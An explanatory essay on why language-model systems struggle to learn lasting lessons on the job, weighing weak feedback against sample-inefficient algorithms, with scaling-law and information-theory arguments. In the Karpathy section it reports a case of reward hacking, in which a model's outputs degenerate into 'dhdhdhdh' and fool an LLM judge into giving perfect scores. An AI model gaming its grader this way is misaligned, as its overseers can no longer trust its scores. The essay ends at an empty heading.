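# Whether weak feedback or sample-inefficient algorithms limit AI learning on the job

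## Learning on the job and the two explanations of why AI does it badly

Learning on the job is lasting improvement at a particular job through doing it. People do this routinely. A few corrections in the first weeks can change how a new employee works for years. AI systems built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, do it poorly. They often apply a correction within a conversation but repeat the mistake in the next one. Many authors call this ability continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence.

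There are two main explanations of why AI learns on the job less well than people do. One is that people have better learning algorithms, the procedures that turn experience and feedback into changed behaviour. The other is that people receive richer feedback and interpret it better. Knowing which is right would help forecast whether the share of jobs that AI can learn by doing will grow in small steps over years (gradual arrival) or jump within months (abrupt arrival).

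### A correction to a memo

Suppose a new analyst and an AI system each draft a memo to a client who has asked how much a refinancing would save. Both drafts open with a page on interest rates, give the saving on page two and attach an appendix of assumptions. The manager sends both the same note: "lead with the number the client asked for; the appendix goes to legal." A month later, the analyst opens her memos with the figure and sends the appendices to the legal department before the memos go out. The AI system fixed its first draft within seconds, but its new memos still open with a page on interest rates.

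For the note to change next month's memo, the manager has to give the correction, and the learner has to interpret it, generalise it to other memos and retain it. These four steps are only a way to organise the argument and do not come from any established theory of learning.

A feedback signal is any information a learner receives about how its attempt went. The manager's note is rich feedback because it describes what went wrong and how to fix it. An edited draft or a program's error message would also count. A mark of four out of ten would have been a scalar reward, which is a single score for a whole attempt, and neither learner could have told from it that the number was in the wrong place. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use language as feedback, places training methods on a spectrum by how much they compress feedback, from those that keep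 the full written critique to those that reduce a judgement to a single scalar.

Interpretation includes credit assignment, or working out which parts of an attempt caused its success or failure. The note gives most of the information needed to do this for the opening of the memo, but very little for the appendix. It leaves unclear whether the lawyers should approve the appendix or the client should never see it. Some corrections are also easy to mistake for casual remarks. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) describes a memory system for AI agents (models that use software tools as well as write) and gives the example of an aside asking for the USD symbol next to monetary amounts.

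A learner can apply a correction too narrowly or too broadly. One that has only memorised "put the saving first" is stuck when the next client's question has three numbers for an answer, or none. Vahdat and Vaezipoor test for this by correcting an agent's work on one company and then asking it about another, where the correction has to carry over with its qualifiers ("for enterprise clients") intact. On overly broad application, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found in *RLVF* that models with a one-sentence instruction in the prompt, such as a ban on emojis in emails to one's boss, also changed their behaviour where the instruction did not apply. The equivalent here would be a system that sends legal the appendix to documents legal has no reason to see.

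Retention means that the lesson still holds next month, after dozens of unrelated tasks. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can have a correction on hand and still not act on it, so a good notebook would not solve the whole problem. The paper took corrections that users had given to coding agents and built 19 new tasks with 29 points where an agent could follow or ignore a user's known preference. Six models followed 31.6% of the preferences with no reminder, and only 55.0% with the full list of rules in front of them, when nothing depended on memory. Sometimes an agent repeated the rule in its plan and then broke it. The set is small and hand-picked, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary work.

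### Where each explanation puts the fault

On the feedback view, the problems are in giving and interpreting feedback. The analyst had more to learn from than the note. She could ask what "goes to legal" meant, she may have heard the manager on the phone to the client, and she saw what happened to her colleagues' memos. The AI system had only the note's thirteen words. On the algorithm view, the problems are in interpreting feedback, generalising from it and retaining it, so the analyst would do more with exactly the same information and retain it longer.

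The two views overlap where the learner interprets feedback, and much of the disagreement is about that step. A learner that works out why the manager complained has in effect produced richer feedback for itself. One can credit that to the signal or to the procedure that processed it, and the choice is partly a matter of labeling. It matters when someone has to decide what to fix, because getting better comments from managers and developing better training procedures are different projects.

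Prior knowledge, meaning what a learner knew or had built into it before the task began, complicates both explanations. The analyst knows that lawyers worry about assumptions a client might later rely on, so "the appendix goes to legal" is enough to correct her. Someone without that background would need several more corrections, even with the same brain and the same manager.

### How a language model acquires its skills

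A language model is a network of artificial neurons. Its weights, or parameters, are stored numbers that set how strongly one neuron influences another. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. Each adjustment is a weight update, a change to the weights that persists after the session ends. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge of grammar, finance or the tone of a client memo.

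Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) comes later. Developers choose tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code with tests. The model attempts each task many times, the program marks the attempts, and weight updates make the successful ones more likely and the failures less likely. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says the model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. He adds that the model needs some chance of finding a correct solution at the start, since otherwise there is no success to reinforce.

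In its simplest form, RLVR gives only a single number as a reward for each attempt. If a failed attempt contains nine good steps and one blunder, all ten receive the same reward, and it takes many attempts to identify the blunder. The memo is even harder to grade automatically, because a program could check that a figure appears in the first line, but could hardly check that it is the figure this client cared about.

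After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed. Praising or scolding a chatbot does not change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and a chatbot that seems to remember someone is reading notes from a separate database. Developers keep the weights fixed because malicious users could steer a model that updated itself on every comment, and because new training can damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn* says such forgetting is as inevitable in modern models as in the tiny networks of 35 years ago. Lampinen argues that scale and pretraining have greatly reduced it, and points out that the usual sequence of training stages could not work if each stage wiped out the one before. That seems a strong argument that forgetting is not inevitable, but it does not show that thousands of small updates from thousands of workplaces would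 be safe.

An agent can learn on the job, as defined above, without changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that an agent with fixed weights and an external memory of verdicts and after-the-fact corrections solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. An improvement can be stored in notes, weights or both, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) argues for studying the two together.

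### Fast learning in the session, slow learning in the weights

The AI system in the example fixed its draft at once through in-context learning, which is adaptation to information in the current session without any change to the weights. The manager's note sits in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time, and can influence every word the model writes afterwards. One note can be enough, which is impressive by the usual measure, sample efficiency (how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill). Learning through weight updates takes far more data. Good generalisation from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, often takes hundreds to thousands of examples, and Patel estimates that pretraining uses close to a million times as many words as a person meets before adulthood.

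A model can learn quickly in context but slowly through weight updates because the two are separate procedures. Engineers wrote the rule for updating weights, which makes small adjustments to numbers that the model's other skills also depend on. A large adjustment in response to one memo could damage those skills. The ability to learn in context develops through these updates during training, without engineers writing a rule for it. Ordinary text is full of passages whose later words depend on names, instructions and examples that came earlier, so a model trained to predict text learns to make good use of what it has just read.

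A model's working state and its weights also store information at very different densities. In a second essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel (2026) compares the two for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. As the model reads, its working state grows by about 320 kilobytes per token. Dividing the total size of its weights by the 15 trillion tokens of its training text gives about 0.075 bits per token, some 35 million times less. These figures don't directly measure skill, but they help explain how a session can hold the exact wording of a note while training keeps only a faint trace of most sentences. A working state that grows this fast also cannot simply accumulate for a whole career.

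Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) directly compared learning from context with learning by fine-tuning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. In one test, they used statements about fictional celebrities, for example that an invented person directed an invented film, and asked for the name given the description. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, was nearly perfect when it had all the statements in its context. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on the same statements, with these names always before the descriptions, its accuracy was close to zero.

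The gap was smaller in other tests. Fine-tuning achieved some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, coherent body of knowledge, and some inferences were hard with either method. The researchers also had a model write rephrasings of the training statements and inferences from them. Adding these to the fine-tuning data brought performance close to that of in-context learning, and sometimes above it. The ordinary weight-update procedure could therefore work once the data stated the implications explicitly. The experiment shows that the procedure failed to draw an easy inference on its own, but it doesn't settle the dispute in favor of the algorithm view. It also mostly concerns facts, and a habit such as leading with the client's number may behave differently.

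A natural idea is to use fast learning in context to guide the slower updates to a model's weights. Self-distillation trains a model to behave as if certain information were in its context, even when it isn't. In the memo example, the aim would be for the model to keep leading with the number once the manager's note is no longer in its context.

### Patel's essay and the first replies

The current form of the dispute owes much to *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). The essay, published in June 2025, called the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help with essays. He rated the results five out of ten and complained that they didn't improve.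 A model would begin to understand his preferences a few paragraphs into a session, then lose all of that when the session ended. He compared refining a prompt to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role.

Patel's essay contains both explanations but does not separate them. His complaint that "there's no way to give a model high level feedback" is about the feedback signal. He is praising his human editors' ability to learn when he says that they improved by noticing small things for themselves, without anybody building a training environment for each subtask.

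Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, collected many of the early replies and argued in his own that much of the trouble was lack of effort. He suggested that if a few paragraphs of Patel's prose put a model on the right track, every session could start with many such paragraphs. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suspected that the limitation would hold until someone found a "magic trick" that removed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, agreed with most of the essay but gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research.

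The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave the reply most relevant to the two explanations. He thought people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and updating efficiently on it, which he considered no different in kind from reinforcement learning. He thought models judged their own work less reliably than people do and learned less from each update. Poor self-assessment is a shortage of usable feedback, and small gains per update are a weakness of the algorithm, so Greenblatt in effect endorsed both explanations and treated each as a matter of degree.

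Greenblatt also doubted that learning on the job was the main obstacle, arguing that something else limited models first on most useful tasks. In software engineering, models in mid-2025 could not match a person who had three hours to work, usually because they were poor agents or got confused. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert went further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that continual learning as Patel described it does not matter for the path AI progress is on. Greenblatt's point was fair for the models of the time, but it will weaken as systems become more competent on their first day, because more of the remaining gap between them and a good employee will come from what the employee has learned on the job.

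## The case that AI learning algorithms are the limit

People who think algorithms are the limit usually start with how much data a model needs. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour has taken in some 200 million by adulthood. Developers train the most capable models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel puts the gap at a million-fold, which would take 200 trillion tokens, but even at ten trillion a model trains on 50,000 times as much text as the person takes in.

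The raw amount of pretraining data is weak evidence about learning on the job. Pretraining starts from nothing and covers every subject in dozens of languages, and the resulting model knows far more facts than any person. A new employee is already educated, so a fairer comparison would measure how much experience a pretrained model and an educated person each need to learn one more skill.

### One more skill

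Patel also compares pretrained models with educated people, and this is his better argument. He writes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but a pretrained model does. His evidence is the industry that supplies AI companies with expert work. Firms such as Mercor and Surge advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and for consultants to write sample market research. By Patel's account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write model answers and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. The industry earns billions of dollars a year. Since the models are already pretrained, a lack of the earlier learning that people get in childhood can't explain why they need so many examples.

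Patel also doubts that developers have made models learn much more from each example in recent years. The research group Epoch AI found that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Patel infers from this short gap that data drives most progress, because a rival can collect a model's answers through its public interface but can't see its developer's training methods. The inference is loose, since those methods also spread through published papers and through researchers who change employers.

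The argument from marginal skills also has a gap, because AI companies buy more examples than their models need to do adequate work. A company with hundreds of millions of users wants a model that can handle every odd variety of Word file with few errors, and, as Patel points out, it can spread the cost over billions of sessions. A model can also often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once, as long as the documentation stays in its context. To measure the difference in sample efficiency properly, Patel would need to plot skill against number of examples for a person and a model that started from the same documentation, and he offers no such curve.

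Inefficient learning would be a problem for skills that few customers share. A company can afford hundreds of experts to teach a model a skill that millions of customers need, but nobody will hire them to teach it how one manager likes her memos. Much of what people learn on the job is similarly specific.

### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel writes that even with 16 years of general physical experience added, this is at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo has driven 200 million autonomous miles, which would take eight million hours at an average of 25 miles an hour. That is about 85 times the teenager's waking hours, or close to two orders of magnitude, which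 is less than Patel's estimate. Including Waymo's simulated driving or the much larger mileage of Tesla's customers would raise that ratio.

Mileage is a poor measure of how much data a learning algorithm needs. Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project and at first relied on many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to detect when a light turned green. No single algorithm learned to drive from Waymo's 200 million miles. The company also wants what it calls "demonstrably safe AI", a standard that few sixteen-year-olds with 20 hours' practice would meet.

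Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on how the brain learns, has a version of the argument that avoids most of these problems. He agrees that the teenager's earlier life counts, so he imagines giving a learning algorithm 18 years' worth of experience roaming virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading books, then thirty hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes argues that no known general-purpose algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it already, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

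Byrnes doesn't accept the objection that such an algorithm might produce a network too large for the computer in a car, and a first demonstration could run in a data centre and drive a simulated car. His inference from the fact that nobody has done it is shakier. An artificial childhood would be an expensive experiment with an uncertain result, and a company under pressure to launch a taxi service might reasonably prefer to collect more miles of driving data. The argument shows that nobody has such a system working today, but not whether engineers could build one by combining and enlarging methods they already know.

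### Evolution and the senses

A common objection to all these comparisons is that evolution has already done a person's pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome is too small for that. He puts it at three gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. The genome holds even less than he says, since three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes. That isn't enough to specify the strength of every connection in a trained brain. Patel thinks evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which measure the error that learning tries to reduce. He thinks the brain's connections take shape during life.

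If he is right, the objection supports the algorithm view, because what people inherit is largely a better way of learning. But while the genome's 750 megabytes limit how much knowledge evolution could have passed on, they leave plenty of room for useful assumptions, for instance that objects continue to exist when out of sight. A few good assumptions can save a learner a great deal of data.

Another objection is that word counts leave out everything people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that, counting the senses, a person takes in the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which is still at least ten times less than ten trillion. Some estimates based on the raw capacity of the optic nerve are far higher. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, considers raw capacity meaningless because most sensory input is predictable. For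 example, someone looking at a computer screen sees nearly the same picture from one second to the next.

Patel and Byrnes also point to people who lack a sense. Byrnes estimates that vision makes up over 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain, yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense directly matters. This is good evidence that the volume of visual data does not explain human learning, but weaker evidence against the value of interaction. Deafblind people still handle objects and feel the result, and the people they converse with through touch notice when they misunderstand. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but he gives no count, and a deaf child in a family of fluent signers has conversation all day, as a hearing child does.

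*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of children who grow up without exposure to a grammatical language and create one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained only on ungrammatical text would not begin to write grammatically. More data can't explain how the children did this, because they had no grammatical examples to learn from. But an inborn disposition towards grammar could explain it just as well as a better learning algorithm could.

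### Brain size and the scaling law

Perhaps people learn from less data simply because their brains are bigger. Larger networks learn more from each example. According to Patel, the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, while a frontier model has roughly five trillion parameters. If one synapse is worth about one parameter, models 10 to 100 times larger might learn from as little data as people do.

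His reply relies on the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to the results of several hundred training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss even a perfect model would have, since text can't be fully predicted. The second term is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because the data is. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

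Patel states that even an infinite number of parameters would cut the data needed for a given loss by only a factor of about ten. One can derive this in a few steps. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must therefore use about 1% less data. The best split is the point where that trade no longer changes the loss, which occurs when

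αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point the size penalty equals β/α times the data penalty, so the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let N grow without limit. The size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can rise until it equals the old total without making the loss any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that now suffices,

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β, and so D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is a factor of about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the original fit in 2024, and their corrected exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, give a factor of about 7. For a model 20 times larger, which would match Patel's figure for the brain, the saving is only a factor of four to five.

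These numbers are small compared with the gap between models and people. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has seen 100,000 times as many words as a young adult. Dividing that by 8.5 still leaves a factor of nearly 12,000. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

The derivation assumes that developers split their budget between model size and data in the best way for training. In practice they often train a smaller model on more data, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Such a model has a larger size penalty, so it would gain more from being made larger. If it has used ten times the best amount of data for its size, the possible saving rises to a factor of about 29 with either set of constants, and Patel's conclusion still easily holds.

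The more serious problem is that the formula concerns pretraining loss, which can have a very uneven relationship to performance on real tasks, as a commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's newsletter pointed out. Below some level of loss, a model might start to learn new tasks from far fewer examples, either in context or through reinforcement learning. The formula could not predict this, because none of its terms describes how fast a trained model learns a new job.

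Another reader objected that people would score far worse than language models at predicting the next token. Branwen makes the same observation about GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, which already seems to predict text better than people do but is much worse at real work. This undermines Patel's conclusion about human scaling curves. The formula gives the data needed to reach a certain loss, and people become good at their jobs without ever reaching that loss, so the formula can't place them on any curve. It does support the narrower claim that developers could not pretrain today's kind of model to today's loss on a childhood's worth of text just by making it bigger. It doesn't directly show whether a bigger model would need fewer corrections to a memo.

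Branwen thinks the problem is how developers train models, but he would keep existing types of network and train them differently. He proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets, with much bigger weight updates than usual. He presents this as a speculative idea, and expects such a network to perform poorly until late in training and then generalise far better than current models. If it worked, the limit would lie in the training recipe, and fixing it would not require a discovery about the brain.

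### What Byrnes thinks is missing

Byrnes expects a deeper change. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, and nobody knows how they work. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people used one brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which had any obvious connection to survival on the savannah. Byrnes takes this as proof that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that language models lack it. He guesses that an AI built on it could train from scratch to human level on something like one consumer gaming graphics chip. He bases that guess mainly on his opinions about what the brain computes, and only a little on sample efficiency.

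Byrnes argues that simple ideas can take a long time to find, in response to the objection that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now, given the money at stake. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them an elegant framework, and suitcases went without wheels for far longer than they needed to.

Branwen is more sceptical that the brain has a secret of this kind. Researchers have proposed many biologically plausible learning rules since 1949, and all have done worse than backpropagation, or at best about as well. Backpropagation calculates how each weight in an artificial network contributed to an error. Branwen quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who wondered whether GPT-4 has "a much better learning algorithm than us." A good biologically plausible rule may still be undiscovered, but decades of failed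 candidates make it harder to assume that the brain's advantage comes from its learning rule, since brains also differ from models in size, inheritance and experience.

Byrnes suggests that the missing piece is a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet discovered. RLVR is model-free, meaning the system adjusts its behaviour after real attempts without learning a separate model of its surroundings in which it could practise. A model-based learner also learns to predict the results of its actions. It can then simulate many actions, estimate how well each would turn out, and use those estimates to improve its behaviour. When a real outcome differs from its prediction, it corrects its model, which makes later simulated practice more accurate.

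In the memo example, the manager's note would change the analyst's picture of her manager as well as discourage one opening paragraph. She could then imagine a memo to a different client, or one with three possible headline figures, and picture the manager's reaction to each draft. One real correction would support dozens of imagined ones. If people learn in roughly this way, they would look very sample-efficient to anyone who counted only the real corrections.

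Existing systems show that the principle works in limited settings. Dreamer 4 learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft using only recordings of people playing. It learned a simulation of the game from them and practised inside it. Other model-based systems have beaten human scores on many Atari games after about two hours of play. These systems need less experience because they do more computing on each piece of it, but a game is far simpler than an office. Language models also have some of this ability, since one that reasons in writing before it answers can consider how a client might react. But they lack a reliable way to practise against such predictions and keep the resulting improvement.

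Byrnes doesn't think a language model could acquire this ability by copying people. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) considers a model that has learned to imitate the outputs of a system that keeps changing its own weights as it learns. The imitator's weights are fixed once training ends, so it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only its temporary working state, which Byrnes calls impossible. A participant in the same discussion suggested letting the model learn in context and then training its weights to reproduce what it had learned, which is close to self-distillation. That would avoid the objection to fixed weights, but it would still need a training procedure that could turn a few lessons into lasting skill without damaging the rest of the model. Proponents of the algorithm view think current procedures do this poorly.

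### What the view predicts

If the learning algorithm is the limit, a model that receives the same corrections as a person will still lag behind. To test this fairly, researchers would start with a person and a model with similar knowledge of the work. They would give both identically worded notes, let neither ask questions or watch colleagues, and test both on new cases weeks later. The algorithm view predicts that the person would need fewer notes to reach the same standard and would apply them more sensibly to unfamiliar clients. If the model did well within a single session, that would not count against the view, which concerns lasting improvement.

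The view also predicts that models will learn more slowly than people even where feedback is rich. In programming, compilers and tests return detailed error messages within seconds, so weak feedback is a less plausible explanation for slow learning there than in most office work. A model that works in one company's code for months should still learn the quirks of that code more slowly than a new programmer who sees the same errors. And if researchers keep the algorithm fixed and improve the feedback, the gains should run out while people are still well ahead. The view would be much weaker if ordinary weight updates, given detailed enough comments, let a model learn a job from about as many corrections as a person needs.

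## The case that weak feedback is the limit

People who think weak feedback is the limit say that AI models learn slowly for the same reason an employee would if each memo got only a mark out of ten and no comments. An evaluator often knows why an attempt failed, but current training keeps only a number. If this view is right, a model needs hundreds of attempts because each number contains so little information, and any other learner would need a great many too.

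### The information in a mark

Information theory makes it possible to work out how little a mark contains. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If an attempt passes with probability p, a pass/fail mark carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, when half of all attempts pass. Now suppose a model passes 1% of the time. A pass is a surprise worth log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, but it comes only once in a hundred attempts. Each failure is what everyone expected and is worth about 0.014 bits. The average comes to roughly 0.08 bits per attempt, and at one pass in a thousand it drops to 0.011. Marks are therefore least informative on hard tasks, where the learner needs the most help. A finer scale adds less than one might expect, since a mark from one to ten carries at most 3.3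 bits.

In the memo example, suppose the manager might want any one of 1,000 changes, all equally likely as far as the learner knows. If a draft tries one change and fails, the learner can rule out only that change. The comment "Lead with the number the client asked for" might rule out 990, leaving ten because it doesn't specify whether the figure belongs in the title, the first sentence or a box at the top. Narrowing 1,000 possibilities to ten takes 6.6 bits of information, about the same as 82 pass/fail marks provide when 1% of attempts pass.

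Only some of the bits a learner receives are useful for the task. A long comment about fonts contains plenty of information, but none about the memo's opening. The manager's choice of "lead with" over "start with" is also information in the technical sense, but it makes no difference to the next memo. But an analyst who has narrowed "goes to legal" to two possible meanings needs only one more bit. The count also applies only to a learner who understands the sentence and has a fair idea of which changes are possible.

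The arithmetic gives the most that any learner could learn from marks, but current training may fall well short of that. If a model takes 5,000 attempts to learn what an ideal learner could learn from 82 marks, weak feedback accounts for only a small part of its slowness, and the algorithm accounts for the rest.

### Karpathy's complaint about outcome rewards

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, made the best-known version of the complaint. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that reinforcement learning amounts to "sucking supervision through a straw". He described a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and gets the right answer in three. Training then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns the model took before it recovered. Wrong turns should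 be more common in failed attempts, so these errors partly cancel, but only over many attempts.

Karpathy said that a person would never make hundreds of attempts. After finding a solution, a person would review it and work out which parts had gone well. He knew of nothing equivalent in the language models of the time, though papers that tried to add it were beginning to appear.

Marking every step of an attempt, which researchers call process supervision, would strengthen the feedback, but Karpathy argued that partial credit is hard to automate. A program can compare a final answer with the answer key, but a half-finished solution needs a judge, and developers often use another language model. The model in training then finds outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly. In one case he recalled, the rewards suddenly jumped to perfect scores. The model's solutions began sensibly and then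 turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge had never seen and rated as certainly correct. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but other nonsense strings will still get high scores. He thought training against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

It is hard to fix learning by fixing feedback, because detailed feedback has to stay accurate while a model searches for ways to score well on it. A manager would notice a memo that ended in "dhdhdhdh", but she can't read thousands of drafts. Karpathy himself hopes partly for better algorithms. He expects models will have to review their solutions and train on examples drawn from those reviews, and he thinks the field needs "three or four or five more" major changes of that kind.

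### Whether a single number is necessary

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* argues that developers reduce feedback to a single number out of habit, because they built their algorithms around scalar rewards, and that learning from experience doesn't require it. In its example, a judge likes a cake's ganache and chocolate shavings but wants far more cherries, and writes down only "4/5". The baker may have to bake many more cakes to find out about the cherries. The judge had already done the thinking, so a written comment would have taken little extra effort. Similarly, a research agent can spend 5 to 30 minutes on one task and leave a detailed record of errors and tool use, but training reduces all of it to a score.

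The post's other example is a search for drug molecules that bind to a protein. One candidate scores 5.04 and another 4.24, which suggests building on the first. A table of their chemical properties is far more useful. It shows that the first molecule binds less strongly despite its higher score, probably because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that would let it form an electrical bond with the protein. A chemist would keep the first molecule's core and add an amine. Software calculated these properties, so rich feedback doesn't always require a person to write comments, though it does require a reader who knows what an amine does.

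Scoring every step would not solve this problem, according to Stanford AI Lab. A score can help locate a mistake, but it doesn't identify what went wrong or suggest a fix.

Training on a single number is more than a habit, because a number goes straight into the formula that updates a model's weights. Written feedback doesn't specify which weights to change, so somebody has to design a procedure that turns it into an update. The lab's own method, Feedback Descent, avoids this by leaving the weights alone and having a language model revise a piece of text in response to comments. That is reasonable when the product is a molecule or a prompt. But using richer feedback to build lasting skill into the weights also means changing the algorithm, which makes it hard to tell whether the limit is weak feedback or sample-inefficient algorithms.

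### Corrections as messages

How much a learner gets from a correction also depends on whether it treats the correction as a message. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) distinguish between treating praise as a reward, a pleasant experience to get more of, and treating it as information about value, a sign that the action leads to something good later. They argue, mostly from theory and a review of earlier work, that people learn best from each other in the second way.

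The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that some of the same researchers published in 2015. Participants used rewards and punishments to teach a virtual dog to reach a goal by a particular path. Almost all of them rewarded the dog for each stretch of the path as well as for arriving. Some of the dogs ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which is designed to collect as much reward as possible. These dogs learned to walk back and repeat part of the path for more rewards. People kept rewarding them anyway, as if the dogs would understand each reward to mean "good, keep going".

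Treating praise as information also helps to explain why taught behaviour can outlast the praise. An agent that only wanted the reward should stop once the reward stops. Ho and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Cooke and colleagues in which children received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, these children still ate more of it than children who had only been offered it. This fits the theory, though the rewarded children may also have got used to the vegetable by tasting it more.

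A learner who asks why the teacher is unhappy can learn about actions that nobody has corrected yet. In one of the paper's examples, a toddler climbs onto a chair to reach a shiny object on the kitchen counter. His mother knows it is a butcher's knife and scolds him while he is still on the chair. If he understands that she objects to where he is heading, he also learns not to climb onto the counter or play with the object. Similarly, if the analyst concludes from her manager's note that the client is short of time, she will probably shorten the page on interest rates without being told.

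The evidence for these inferences is circumstantial, by the paper's own account. Much of it comes from studies of imitation. In one, 18-month-olds watched an adult try and fail to do something, then did what the adult had intended. At the time, few experiments had tested whether people interpret rewards and punishments with the same skill.

### Learning from what teachers mean

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) later tested this with ordinary language in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, pairing 208 people for a simple game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes whose values were hidden. The other, the teacher, could see the values and then sent whatever messages they liked. Each pair played ten levels. Teachers mostly sent descriptions at first, such as "the light-blue squares are high valued", and moved towards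 plain praise or criticism as the learner improved.

The researchers then built artificial learners and paired them with new human teachers. A "literal" learner used only the positive or negative feeling that a message openly expressed. A "pragmatic" learner updated its beliefs in the same way, but it also took a bare mention such as "pink circles" as a recommendation and assumed that features the teacher left out probably didn't matter. Averaged over the ten levels, the literal learner got 34.7% of the highest possible score and the pragmatic one 42.8%. Human learners, who had the slight advantage of also seeing their scores, got 44.3%.

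Two assumptions about how people talk therefore closed most of the gap without more feedback. This supports the claim that interpretation matters a great deal, but not the claim that the signal is at fault, since the literal learner's teachers could write just as freely. The game has only nine kinds of object, and the researchers could write the assumptions in by hand. Today's language models usually understand a remark like "pink circles" without such help, but a training procedure that receives only a score doesn't use that ability.

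Another test kept the same learner but changed the feedback. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2% on new levels with only descriptive messages, 50.4% with only praise and criticism, and 31.7% with only messages about what it should have done, such as "top left would have been better". A learner can be told exactly the right action and still learn little from it, because the best objects will be in a different corner on the next level. The manager's note would have had the same weakness if it had said "move the figure on page two to the top".

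People can also ask what a comment meant. If "goes to legal" has two equally likely readings, the answer to one question supplies one bit of information, about twelve times as much as a pass/fail mark on a task with a 1% pass rate. A commenter on the online essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argued that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas a model in pretraining reads whatever text comes next. Reinforcement learning gives a model feedback on its own mistakes, but in its simplest form the model can't ask the grader what it got wrong.

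### Reward functions supplied by evolution

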